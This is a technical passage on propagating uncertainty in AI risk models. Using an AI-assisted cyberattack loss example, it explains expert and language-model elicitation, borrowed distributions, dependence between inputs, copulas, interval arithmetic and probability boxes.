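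In AI risk, test questions that resemble the real ones are hard to find. Cybersecurity experts who accurately estimate the cost of past ransomware attacks may not accurately estimate the effect of a future AI model.

### Language models as experts

SaferAI also asks language models for estimates, because human experts are scarce and slow. Murray and colleagues gave a model five detailed profiles of cybersecurity specialists and averaged the answers. The estimates of how much an AI would help attackers rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks it could do. They changed sensibly when the researchers altered the attacker's skill or the target's defences, and they closely matched the trends and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. Estimates based on two benchmarks of similar skills differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

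These tests measure consistency and agreement, but a forecaster can be consistent and still wrong, and none of the tests measures how often a range contains the true value. Five profiles of the same model may also share its mistakes, in which case their close agreement would be a poor reason for a narrow range. Cooke's test questions would check the ranges more directly. Researchers could ask a model for percentiles of quantities that became known only after its training data ended, then count how often the true values fall within the ranges it gave.

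### Borrowing a distribution from something similar

If a factor has almost no data, Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing the distribution of a related phenomenon that has plenty. An analyst can do this in two ways. The first is to start with the distribution of, for example, conventional warehouse robots' picking times, and add a small probability, ε, of a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution to represent rare AI failures. The second is to start by assuming that the AI system behaves like the system it replaces, then refit the distribution as data arrives and switch to another distribution family if the fit is poor.

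Perrier illustrates this with an invented delivery business that hands forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery to AI. In one version of the simulation, full automation lowers the average total cost from 13.0 to 11.8 but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. Perrier made up the parameters, so these results illustrate the method but are not evidence about real warehouses. The simulation also shows how easy it is to misspecify a tail. It draws "extreme" forecasting errors from a lognormal distribution with a mean of about 3.7, while ordinary errors have a typical size of about 8, so the "extreme" errors are usually smaller despite the lognormal's heavy tail.

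In the cyberattack model, the organisation might use the distribution of damage from attacks that didn't involve AI. This is reasonable if the same factors limit the damage in both cases, such as how much a victim can pay or how quickly it can restore its systems from backups. It fails if past losses were small because skilled attackers had no time to exploit every system they entered, and AI removes that constraint. It also fails if the records cover only the attacks that victims chose to report.

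New data will correct the middle of a borrowed distribution much sooner than its tail. If 2% of AI-assisted attacks cause an extreme loss, there is a 50% chance that none of the first 34 attacks will. By the time the organisation has observed enough attacks to estimate ε, attackers may have switched to other AI models.

### When several families fit equally well

A better curve fit rarely settles which distribution to use. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) fitted two families to 6,864 expert assessments: the stepped histogram of maximum entropy and the metalog, a flexible smooth curve. The two differed most outside the experts' 5th and 95th percentiles. In studies where experts had given five percentiles, the researchers removed the 25th and 75th and tried to recover them from the other three.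 Neither family recovered them well, so the smooth curve did not reliably match what the experts had in mind.

The choice of distribution even affected how many experts passed a test that is sensitive to the tails. The pass rate was 46% with the histogram and 17% with the metalog.

One response is to run the model with every plausible family of distributions and report all the results. Suppose the organisation will buy insurance if the chance of an average yearly loss above $25m is more than 1%. The chance is above 1% with the uniform, triangular, lognormal and log-uniform distributions, so the organisation should buy insurance whichever of the four is right. If the threshold is 5%, only the uniform and triangular distributions give a chance above it, so the decision depends on which distribution is used. Averaging the four results would give about 9% and hide this disagreement.

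Such a list still covers only the shapes that somebody thought to include. The alternative is to calculate bounds without choosing a distribution. If all the organisation knows about damage is that $0.2m, $1m and $5m are the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, then the chance of damage above $4m is at least 5%, because 5% of the probability lies above $5m. It is at most 50%, because the other half lies below $1m. Every distribution with those percentiles falls within these bounds, including the lognormal at 8% and the histogram at 16%. A probability box can carry the bounds through the rest of the calculation.

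## How does dependence between inputs change the result?

The simulations so far treated the factors as independent. Two factors are dependent if knowing the value of one gives information about the other. Dependence can change the result more than the choice of distribution does.

Suppose a company's email filter has a 0.2 probability of missing a ransomware attack, and its backups have a 0.3 probability of failing. The company loses its data only if both happen. If the events are independent, the probability of this is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. But if the same overstretched IT department looks after both, a missed attack makes it more likely that the backups will fail too, so the probability of losing the data is higher than 0.06. Depending on how the two failures are related, it can range from zero, if they never coincide, to 0.2, if the backups fail every time the filter does.

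These limits are the Fréchet bounds, and Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, give a short proof of them. Two events can't both happen more often than either happens alone, so the probability of both is at most the smaller of the two probabilities. For the lower limit, start from the probability that at least one event happens:

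P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

This can't exceed 1, so P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. It can't be negative either. Together:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

These bounds are the tightest possible without information about the dependence, because each one is the exact result under some pattern of dependence. If an analyst knows only that the dependence is positive, the lower bound rises to the value under independence, so the company's range becomes 0.06 to 0.2.

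The gap widens with more events. Ten events with a probability of one half each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all happening if they are independent, but the upper bound is still one half. A model that multiplies the probabilities of the steps of an attack may therefore give a result that is far too low if an expert estimates each step on its own. If she instead estimates each step assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, the product is right whatever the dependence between the steps, because P(A and B) always equals P(A) times P(B given A).

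Ferson and colleagues apply the bounds to a tank that a pump fills with compressed air. The tank ruptures if it is defective, if the relay controlling the pump's motor fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with any of three other components. If failures are independent, the probability of a rupture is about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system runs. With no assumption about dependence, it is between 3 and 14 in 100,000. Nearly all of the increase comes from the pressure switch failing together with another component, which has a probability of less than 2 in 100 million under independence but could be as likely as 1 in 10,000 without that assumption. When the researchers specify a weak correlation between the pressure switch and those components, the probability of a rupture returns to 3.5 in 100,000, even though they leave another dependence in the system unknown.

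### The mean of a product

For two uncertain factors X and Y with means E[X] and E[Y], the covariance is the average product of their deviations from those means:

Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] − E[X]E[Y] + E[X]E[Y]. Two of the terms cancel, which leaves

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Independent factors have zero covariance, so the mean of their product is the product of their means. In the cyberattack example with lognormal factors, the means are 161 attempts, a 1.61% chance of success and $1.61m of damage. Their product is $4.2m, the same as in the simulation. Positive covariance raises the mean of the product and negative covariance lowers it.

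Now suppose the three factors are perfectly dependent, so they are always at the same percentile. Each run then uses one random number instead of three. If that number is 0.95, there are 500 attempts, a 5% chance of success and $5m of damage, so the loss is $125m. If it is 0.05, the loss is $8,000. The 90% range is therefore $8,000 to $125m, the same range that came from multiplying all the lows and all the highs. On a natural-log scale, the standard deviation of the loss is three times that of one factor, or 2.935, so the mean is about 74 times the median (e^(2.935²/2)).

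The table also shows two intermediate cases, in which the logarithms of every pair of factors have the same correlation. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

| Correlation | 90% range of yearly loss | Mean | Chance above $25m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $62,000 to $16.2m | $4.2m | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | $37,000 to $27m | $7.5m | 5.4% |
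| 0.5 | $19,000 to $52m | $17.7m | 9.0% |
| 1 (perfectly dependent) | $8,000 to $125m | $74m | 13.6% |

The median is $1m in every row. The $74m mean warrants caution because half of it comes from the one draw in 600 where the loss exceeds $5.5 billion, far beyond anything the experts were asked about. A simulation with 10,000 draws would also estimate this mean imprecisely, with a standard error of about $55m.

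Perfect dependence gives the largest possible mean for these three distributions, but not the largest possible 95th percentile. Other patterns of dependence can raise the 95th percentile above $125m, which is why probability boxes need separate bounds for unknown dependence.

Dependence can also narrow a range. If attackers who make many attempts are always correspondingly less successful, the first two factors cancel out, and the 90% range shrinks to that of damage alone, $0.2m to $5m. Assuming independence therefore does not always understate the risk. But Murray and colleagues expect more attempts when success is more likely, which would widen the range.

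### How the range grows with the number of factors

Suppose a model multiplies n lognormal factors, and each factor's 95th percentile is k times its median. If the factors are independent, the 95th percentile of the product is k to the power √n times its median, by the same reasoning that gave 5^√3 for three factors. If the factors are perfectly dependent, the standard deviations add instead, and the multiple is k to the power n. With a correlation r between the logarithms of every pair, there are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances to add up, so the multiple is

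k^√(n + n(n − 1)r)

Here are the results for k = 5, the value in the cyberattack example.

| Number of factors | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 | Perfectly dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 21 | 125 |
| 5 | 37 | 71 | 3,125 |
| 10 | about 160 | about 1,100 | about 9.8 million |

The middle column is the more worrying one because few models have ten perfectly dependent factors. A correlation of 0.1 is hard to tell from zero, yet with ten factors it makes the upper end of the range about seven times as high. The number of covariances grows with the square of the number of factors, so weak links between many factors can matter more than a strong link between two. If an analyst splits a factor into smaller steps and treats the errors in those steps as independent, the range will also be too narrow.

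### One unknown number used more than once

Inputs can be dependent because they share an unknown quantity, even if the events they describe don't affect each other. Apostolakis and Kaplan pointed out in 1981 that if several identical components have the same unknown failure rate, a simulation must draw that rate once per run and use it for all of them. Drawing it separately for each component treats one unknown rate as several independent ones.

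Drouin and colleagues, whose guidance the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes as NUREG-1855, illustrate this with two valves in parallel. The system fails only if neither valve opens. Let X be the unknown probability that a valve of this type fails to open. If X is the same for both, the probability of system failure is X², with mean

E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X)

This follows from the formula for the mean of a product when Y is X, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Drawing separate values for the two valves leaves out Var(X). With the data from Apostolakis and Kaplan's paper, that error lowers the mean probability of system failure from 6.0 to 2.3 in a million, a factor of 2.7. It also makes the variance of the result about 50 times too small.

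The same mistake is easy to make in the cyberattack model. Suppose there are exactly 100 attempts, all with the same unknown chance of success, whose median is 1%. The probability of a year with no successful attacks is then about 38%, and the probability of ten or more is over 1%. If the simulation wrongly draws a new chance of success for each attempt, the high and low draws average out within each simulated year. The probability of no successful attacks then falls to about 20%, and the probability of ten or more falls below 0.001%.

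Drouin and colleagues call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. Analysts who follow their guidance first group the components whose failure rates come from the same data, then in each run use one draw for the whole group. The most demanding of three levels of analysis always requires this. The other two allow a simpler calculation if the analyst can show that the correlation doesn't matter. Drouin and colleagues warn that showing this may take as much work as including the correlation.

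They also distinguish this effect from common-cause failure, where a single event such as a fire disables several components. Two pumps in different buildings may never fail for the same reason, but an analyst who has underestimated the failure rate of one has underestimated the other too. A model may need to represent both effects. Analysts often simplify a model before propagating uncertainty by discarding combinations of failures that seem too rare to matter. If they judge rarity using separate draws, they may discard a combination that they might have kept with a shared draw.

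The correction is often small in practice. In EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), the electric power industry's companion to the regulator's guidance, the correction raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several sample models. It can be much larger where an accident requires similar valves to rupture together. It also grows with the uncertainty in the shared rate. For two components that share a lognormal failure probability, the true mean is 1.6 times the naive one if the 95th percentile is three times the median, 2.6 times if it is five times the median, and 7.1 times if it is ten times the median. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on pumps and valves, so their ranges are often narrower than those for AI risks.

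### Rank correlation and the Iman–Conover method

Ordinary correlation works poorly for skewed factors because a few huge values can dominate it, and it may not cover the full range from −1 to 1. For two of the lognormal factors in the cyberattack example, it can't go below −0.38, even if one always falls as the other rises. Rank correlation avoids both problems by replacing each value with its position in order of size. It is 1 whenever two factors always rise together and −1 whenever one always falls as the other rises, whatever the shapes of their distributions.

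*Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (Iman and Conover, 1980) showed how to give a sample almost any chosen rank correlations by changing only which input values are combined in each run. The table shows this done by hand for the attempts and chances of success from the earlier five-run Latin hypercube sample.

| Attempts | Chance of success, original pairing | Chance of success, new pairing |
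|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.60% | 0.29% |
| 60 | 1.67% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.5% | 0.60% |
| 167 | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| 350 | 1.0% | 1.67% |

The new pairing raises the rank correlation from −0.1 to 0.8. Both columns contain the same five chances of success, so each factor keeps its distribution, and the sample still has one value from every stratum. But the average number of successful attacks per year rises from 1.7 to 2.6.

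To do this for a large sample, the computer gives each factor a column of scores in random order. Suppose two columns of scores, a and b, are uncorrelated and have the same variance, and the analyst wants a correlation of r. The computer keeps a and replaces b with

r × a + √(1 − r²) × b

which has the same variance and a correlation of r with a. It then rearranges the second factor's sampled values so that the largest is in the same row as the largest new score, the second largest is in the same row as the second largest, and so on. It does the same for the first factor, using a. With more than two factors, a triangular matrix does the mixing. Iman and Conover also correct for any correlation that the random scores happen to have at the start.

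They tested the method on a model of buried radioactive waste, in which the time before groundwater reaches the waste depends on the properties of the surrounding rock. The model had 15 factors, which form 105 pairs. With 100 runs, no pair missed its target correlation by more than 0.036. The errors are larger with small samples. Users of *cornode*, an R function that applies the method, have to check the final correlations because re-pairing can't always reach the target exactly.

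### Copulas and tail dependence

Two factors can be dependent even when their correlation is zero. Suppose an organisation faces 20, 100 or 500 attempts with equal probability. Damage is high at 20 attempts because those attackers choose their targets carefully, low at 100, and high again at 500 because the defenders can't keep up. The rank correlation between attempts and damage is zero, even though the number of attempts determines whether the damage is high.

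Dependence between inputs can greatly change a calculation's result. Ferson and colleagues add two numbers, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. If the numbers are independent, their sum has a 12.5% chance of being below 14. If they are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, the chance can be anywhere from zero to about 40%.

A copula describes the whole dependence instead of summarising it in one number. It is a joint distribution of percentiles, and it combines with the factors' marginal distributions (the distribution of each factor taken alone) to give their joint distribution. For two factors with cumulative distribution functions F and G, Sklar's theorem states that

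P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

where C is the copula. For independent factors, C(u, v) is u × v. For perfectly dependent factors it is min(u, v), and for perfectly opposed ones it is max(0, u + v − 1). The last two are the Fréchet bounds again, so every other copula lies between them.

A simulation with a copula draws a pair of related percentiles, then looks up each factor's value as before. The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which takes two correlated draws from a bell curve and converts each to a percentile. The t copula starts with the same kind of pair but divides both draws by one shared random number before converting them. When that number is close to zero, both draws become extreme.

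The two copulas can have the same correlation and still differ greatly in the tail. In the table, both have a correlation parameter of 0.5 and a Kendall's tau of one third. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation that compares how often two factors move in the same direction with how often they move in opposite directions. The table gives the chance that one factor exceeds a given percentile if the other does.

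| Percentile | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula (4 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 99th | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The last row shows the coefficient of upper tail dependence, the value that this chance approaches as the percentile approaches 100. With a Gaussian copula, the most extreme values of two factors are nearly unrelated unless the correlation is exactly 1. A Gaussian copula would therefore be a poor model if one cause, such as a newly leaked hacking tool, could push both attempts and success rates to record levels. An analyst would need a great deal of data to tell the two copulas apart, because they differ most at the extremes, where there are few observations.

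Choosing a copula is still better than ignoring dependence, as long as the analyst states which one. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) compared several ways of handling dependence in an illustrative decision model, and those that ignored or simplified it gave narrower ranges. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence.

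### Can experts supply the numbers?

Few people have a feel for what a correlation of 0.3 means, but an analyst can ask about something more concrete. For example: "Suppose you learned that the number of attempts was above your middle value. How likely is it that the chance of success is above your middle value too?" An answer of 50% suggests independence. With a Gaussian copula, the answer should equal

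1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

so an answer of 60% implies a correlation of 0.31, and 70% implies 0.59. If those correlations held for every pair in the cyberattack example, the top of the 90% range would be $35m or $61m, compared with $16.2m under independence. An expert who can't say whether her answer is 60% or 70% has still given good evidence that $16.2m is too low.

The number of questions grows quickly, since ten factors make 45 pairs. The answers may also contradict one another. If attempts and the chance of success have a correlation of 0.9, and so do the chance of success and damage, then attempts and damage must have a correlation of at least 0.62. An expert who considers each pair separately could easily say 0.3. *The Iman-Conover Method*, part of the documentation for the statistical software package aggregate, notes that an estimated set of correlations may be mathematically invalid, so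 the analyst may have to check it before using it. Even a valid set does not determine how likely the factors are to take extreme values together.

Another option is to put the cause of the dependence into the model. Suppose nobody knows whether a new AI tool will help attackers more than it helps defenders, and it is equally likely to double both the number of attempts and the chance of success or to halve both. This uncertainty alone accounts for half the variance of each factor on a log scale and gives them a correlation of about 0.5. Experts may find it easier to judge a doubling than a correlation. But the causes can be hard to model. Ferson and colleagues describe an analyst assessing whether exploding rocket boosters could start a wildfire in Florida, who would have to model how the boosters break up and would need a meteorologist's knowledge to link wind, humidity and the season.

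Experts' errors can be dependent even if the factors aren't. Someone who overrates attackers will probably overestimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Cooke's test questions might reveal this link if the same expert's answers are consistently too high or consistently too low, but questions about how attackers behave won't.

Ferson and colleagues call an unjustified assumption of independence "wishful thinking" and would by default assume nothing about dependence. Assuming nothing can give very wide bounds, but an analyst can often work out how much dependence would change a decision. In the earlier insurance example with a 5% threshold, independent lognormal factors give a 2.9% chance of an average yearly loss above $25m, so the organisation doesn't buy insurance. The chance reaches 5% when the correlation between every pair of factors is about 0.17. The experts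 then only have to judge whether the correlation is above or below that value, and if they can't, the organisation shouldn't rely on the 2.9%.

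## What do interval calculations guarantee?

Interval calculation takes the lowest and highest possible value of each factor and works out the lowest and highest possible result. If the true values lie within their limits and the formula is right, the true result must lie within the calculated range. The analyst doesn't need to know the factors' distributions or correlations.

Mathematicians began developing interval arithmetic in the early 1950s, and Ramon Moore gave it its modern form in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. He wanted computers to track their own rounding errors, but the same arithmetic works for any uncertain number.

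### The rules of interval arithmetic

*Practical aspects of interval computation* (Moore, 1968) derives the rules from elementary facts about inequalities. In the table, [a, b] means every number from a to b.

| Operation | Result for [a, b] and [c, d] | Example: [2, 3] and [4, 5] |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | [a + c, b + d] | [6, 8] |
| Difference | [a − d, b − c] | [−3, −1] |
| Product | Smallest to largest of ac, ad, bc and bd | [8, 15] |
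| Quotient | Smallest to largest of a/c, a/d, b/c and b/d | [0.4, 0.75] |

The lowest possible difference is the low end of the first interval minus the high end of the second. The product rule uses all four products of endpoints because multiplying by a negative number reverses order. For example, [−2, 3] × [4, 5] is [−10, 15], and the lower end comes from −2 × 5. The quotient rule works only if the second interval doesn't contain zero.

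In the cyberattack example, all the factors are positive, so multiplying the lowest values gives the lowest product and multiplying the highest values gives the highest. With 20 to 500 attempts a year and a 0.2% to 5% chance of success, the organisation can expect between 0.04 and 25 successful attacks a year. If each causes $0.2m to $5m of damage, the yearly loss is between $8,000 and $125m.

Moore used a sequence to show how intervals reveal lost accuracy. The nth number in the sequence is 1 minus n times the previous number. He started with a value between 0.63 and 0.64. Step n makes the interval n times wider, so after seven steps it was 5,040 times as wide and ran from −39.6 to 10.8, although the true value is about 0.112. Working backwards divides the width by n at each step, so from a value between 0.11 and 0.12 at step seven, Moore recovered the starting value to within about two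 millionths.

### Why the guarantee needs no distribution or dependence model

If the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all lie within their limits, the loss must lie between $8,000 and $125m. This is because raising each input to its high value can't reduce the loss, and lowering each to its low value can't increase it. Since this holds for every combination of inputs, however likely, the mean and all the percentiles of the loss also lie in that range, whatever the distribution.

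Dependence can only rule out combinations of values within the limits. *Towards Puffin* (Gray, De Angelis and Ferson, 2021) gives the example of multiplying a number between 2 and 3 by one between 4 and 5. The product is between 8 and 15. If the second number always falls as the first rises, so that 2 goes with 5 and 3 goes with 4, the product is only between 10 and 12. The wider interval is still correct, but it includes values that can't occur.

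An analyst who knows about a dependence can sometimes use it by splitting the problem into cases. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, estimates how much melamine, an industrial chemical, children might have eaten in chocolate made with adulterated milk powder. The dose per kilogram of body weight is

concentration in milk powder × share of milk powder in chocolate × chocolate eaten per day ÷ body weight

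Older children tend to eat more and weigh more, so the analysts calculated separate intervals for one-year-olds and six-year-olds. The upper limits were 14.2 and 42.7 milligrams per kilogram per day. A single interval for both ages would have combined the weight of the lightest one-year-old with the food intake of the six-year-old who ate the most, giving an upper limit of 85.4.

The guarantee covers only what the formula calculates. In the cyberattack example, the formula gives the average yearly loss, and the loss in a particular year can be higher. If there are 500 attempts a year, each with an independent 5% chance of success, and each success causes $5m of damage, then in about 45% of years more than 25 attacks will succeed and losses will exceed $125m. Interval arithmetic also cannot detect a wrong formula. Moore recalls a physicist who distrusted some computer results and suspected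 rounding errors. An interval calculation showed that these errors were no larger than one in the sixth decimal place. The problem turned out to be an inadequate mathematical description of the physical process.

### When an uncertain number appears twice

Suppose each attack attempt has the same unknown chance of success, x, and attempts are independent. The chance that the first attempt fails and the second succeeds is x(1 − x). If x is between 0.2 and 0.5, then 1 − x is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the product rule gives a range of 0.1 to 0.4, but the true range is 0.16 to 0.25.

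The calculation treated x and 1 − x as unrelated. It got 0.4 by multiplying 0.5 by 0.8, but the first number requires x to be 0.5 and the second requires x to be 0.2. This is the repeated-variable problem, also called the dependency problem. A similar mistake in a Monte Carlo simulation can make the range too narrow, as with the two valves, but in interval arithmetic it can only make the range too wide, so the guarantee still holds.

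The problem can't arise in the cyberattack formula because each factor appears only once. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) states the general result, proved by Moore in 1966, that interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a function if the function is continuous over the intervals and each variable appears at most once in its formula. $8,000 and $125m are therefore the tightest possible limits without further information.

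For other formulas, one remedy is to rewrite them so that each variable appears only once. Completing the square gives

x(1 − x) = 0.25 − (x − 0.5)²

With x between 0.2 and 0.5, the square is between 0 and 0.09, so the result is between 0.16 and 0.25, which is exact.

Rewriting a formula can also remove impossible results. Suppose there are between 100 and 300 AI-assisted attacks, a, and between 100 and 300 other attacks, b. The AI-assisted share is a/(a + b), and naive interval arithmetic gives a range of 17% to 150%. Dividing the top and bottom by a gives 1/(1 + b/a), in which each variable appears once, and the range becomes 25% to 75%.

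Many formulas can't be rewritten this way. *Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase* (2022) notes that such rewriting is generally hard for polynomials. Sometimes removing one repetition creates another, as Gray and colleagues show with the formula for the distance an accelerating object travels. In that case the analyst can calculate both versions and keep the overlap, because the true range lies inside each. If one version gives 1 to 10 and the other gives 2 to 12, the true range lies between 2 and 10.

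### Splitting, monotonicity and optimisation

If rewriting doesn't work, the analyst can split the interval into pieces, calculate a range for each and take the lowest and highest ends. Here is x(1 − x) with three pieces.

| x | 1 − x | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.14 to 0.24 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.20 to 0.30 |

The combined range is 0.14 to 0.30, compared with 0.1 to 0.4 before. With 30 pieces, it is 0.158 to 0.255. For formulas that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, splitting the factors into enough pieces can bring the limits as close to the true range as the analyst likes, but the work grows quickly with the number of factors. Splitting each of ten factors into 30 pieces would produce about 590 trillion combinations.

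Where it applies, monotonicity offers a remedy that takes less computation. A function is monotone in a factor if it only rises or only falls as that factor increases. For x between 0.2 and 0.5, interval arithmetic bounds the slope of x(1 − x), which is 1 − 2x, between 0 and 0.6. The function therefore never falls over this interval, so its values at the two ends give the exact range, from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

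The most general approach is to find the two limits by optimisation. One search looks for the combination of factors that gives the lowest result, and another for the combination that gives the highest. This works even for a "black-box" model, which the analyst can run but can't look inside. But an ordinary search can miss the true maximum, and then the range is too narrow and no longer guaranteed. Uncertainty for Engineers' *Set-based models of uncertainty* therefore calls the results approximate bounds.

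Branch and bound keeps the guarantee by combining optimisation with splitting. Suppose the analyst wants the maximum of x(1 − x) and has found that x = 0.45 gives 0.2475. The table shows that no value of x between 0.2 and 0.3 can give more than 0.24, so she can discard that piece. She then splits the other two pieces and repeats. In the worst case the number of pieces still grows exponentially, and the method requires access to the formula.

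Searching can be slow for large engineering models, where a single run may take hours. In *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict the output interval directly from the input intervals. This was much faster than searching, and the predicted intervals were accurate. However, an accurate prediction can still leave out a possible result.

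### When is it safe to check only the corners?

A common shortcut is to run the model at every combination of the factors' low and high values and report the lowest and highest results. These combinations are the corners of a box whose sides are the factors' intervals. The box has eight corners with three factors and 1,024 with ten.

The shortcut is safe if the model is monotone in each factor whenever the others are held fixed. From any point in the box, an analyst can move one factor at a time to whichever end doesn't lower the result. The last move ends at a corner whose result is at least as high as the starting point's, so the highest result must occur at a corner. The same argument works for the lowest. If the analyst also knows whether increasing each factor raises or lowers the result, she needs only two runs. That is why multiplying all the lows and then all the highs was enough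 for the cyberattack example.

If a model is not monotonic, checking only the corners can give badly wrong bounds. When x is between 0.2 and 0.8, x(1 − x) is 0.16 at both ends, so checking the corners would give exactly 0.16, but the value at x = 0.5 is 0.25. Running the model at the midpoint as well would catch this peak but could miss others. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, x(1 − x)² is 0 at both ends and 0.125 at the midpoint, but its maximum is 0.148, at x = 1/3.

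The software package pyuncertainnumber offers corner checking as the "endpoints method", alongside splitting and numerical search. If a model has a peak that the user hasn't noticed, the endpoints method could produce a range that is too narrow, with no obvious sign of error.

### How a correct interval can mislead

The guarantee holds only if the limits are correct, and experts' limits are often too narrow. In the cyberattack example, raising the upper limit on attempts from 500 to 1,000 would raise the highest possible average loss from $125m to $250m. The largest value in a dataset may not be a true limit either. In the melamine example, the highest concentration measured in milk powder was 2,563 milligrams per kilogram, which would make the upper limit for a one-year-old 6.0 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

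But the samples might not have included the worst batch. The analysts reasoned that nobody would add more melamine than was needed to imitate the nitrogen content of real milk, and this raised the maximum concentration to 6,100. The arithmetic was equally sound in each calculation, but the child's upper limit rose to 14.2 with the new concentration, and then to 33.3 when the analysts also allowed for doubt about the other worst-case values, including whether a one-year-old might eat 100 grams of chocolate a day instead of 50.

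The EFSA document warns that if analysts narrow the inputs to "reasonable" or "realistic" values, nobody can state precisely what the output range means.

Even with true limits, an interval can mislead because it leaves out what the analyst knows about likelihood. Suppose each factor in the cyberattack example has only a 1% chance of being in the top tenth of its range, and the factors are independent. The chance that all three are in the top tenth at once is one in a million, but the interval is still $8,000 to $125m. A reader might also take the interval's midpoint, about $62.5m, as the best guess, although multiplying the factors' middle values gives $1m.

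An analyst who turns an interval into a uniform distribution assumes knowledge they may not have. In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya point out that infinitely many distributions besides the uniform fit between a given minimum and maximum. Gray and colleagues illustrate the problem with five unknown numbers between 0 and 1, whose sum would be dangerous at 4.5 or more. A simulation with independent uniform distributions gives a dangerous sum about 2.5 times in 10,000. If the numbers came from five independent random number generators, that would be a good estimate, and an interval of 0 to 5 would throw away useful information. But if the analyst knows only the limits, all five numbers could be close to 1, so the evidence doesn't support calling a dangerous sum rare.

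## How do probability boxes combine bounds with probabilities?

A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of curves that enclose every distribution consistent with the analyst's evidence. It is a compromise between an interval and a single distribution.

The curves are bounds on the cumulative distribution function F(x), which is the probability that a quantity is at most x. Take damage per success in the cyberattack example, and suppose that $0.2m and $5m are hard limits and $1m is the median. The evidence then allows these values of F(x):

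| Damage, x | Lowest possible F(x) | Highest possible F(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Below $0.2m | 0 | 0 |
| $0.2m to just under $1m | 0 | 0.5 |
| $1m to just under $5m | 0.5 | 1 |
| $5m or more | 1 | 1 |

The chance of damage above $4m is 1 − F($4m), so it lies between 0 and 50%. Either limit could be right. The chance would be zero if every successful attack caused exactly $1m of damage, and 50% if half of them caused $1m and the other half $5m.

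### Where the curves come from

More evidence brings the two curves closer together. Iskandar (2021), in *Probability Bound Analysis*, gives formulas for common combinations of a minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation. If the organisation knew the mean and standard deviation of the damage, the formulas would give the following bounds.

| Known, besides the hard limits | Highest possible chance of damage above $4m |
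|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Median of $1m | 50% |
| Mean of $1.6m | 37% |
| Mean of $1.6m and standard deviation of $1m | 15% |

If a share p of successful attacks cause more than $4m and the rest cause at least $0.2m, the mean in millions is at least 4p + 0.2(1 − p). With a mean of 1.6, p can't exceed 1.4/3.8, which gives the 37% limit. An analyst who knows both the median and the mean can overlay the two p-boxes and keep the region they share, which still gives 37%. That limit is valid, but using both facts in a single calculation lowers it to 33%, because the median implies that half of the attacks cause at least $1m.

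A p-box can also come from a small amount of data. Gray and colleagues describe confidence boxes, which combine the confidence intervals for a quantity at every confidence level. Suppose an organisation has recorded 100 independent attempts and one success. The box's two bounding curves are then beta distributions, one with parameters 1 and 100 and the other with parameters 2 and 99. Together they give a 90% range of 0.05% to 4.7% for the chance of success. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, ranges made this way will contain the true chance at least 90% of the time.

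Bounds on distributions are much older than the term "p-box". Ferson and colleagues' report on dependence traces them to Chebyshev, who in 1874 derived bounds for a quantity whose mean and variance are known. Downs and Williamson (1990), in *Probabilistic arithmetic. I*, showed how a computer could add, subtract, multiply and divide such bounds. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, called the bounds probability boxes and collected many ways of obtaining them. They also suggest that probability boxes could be useful when no fixed distribution exists, for example because a random process changes over time. A chance of success that shifts as attackers learn would be such a case.

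### Free and parametric p-boxes

The p-box for damage is a free p-box, which includes every distribution between its curves, even one whose curve jumps. A parametric p-box includes only distributions from one family, with an interval for each parameter. For example, Normal([−1, 1], [1, 2]) includes every normal distribution with a mean between −1 and 1 and a standard deviation between 1 and 2. To use a parametric p-box, the analyst needs a reason to believe that the true distribution belongs to the family.

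A free and a parametric p-box with the same curves can give different results. Schöbi and Sudret (2017), in *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models*, calculated the probability that a force would push a mass on two springs too far, using six inputs, three of which were p-boxes. That probability was between 0.24% and 0.90% with parametric p-boxes, and between 0.07% and 1.6% with free p-boxes.

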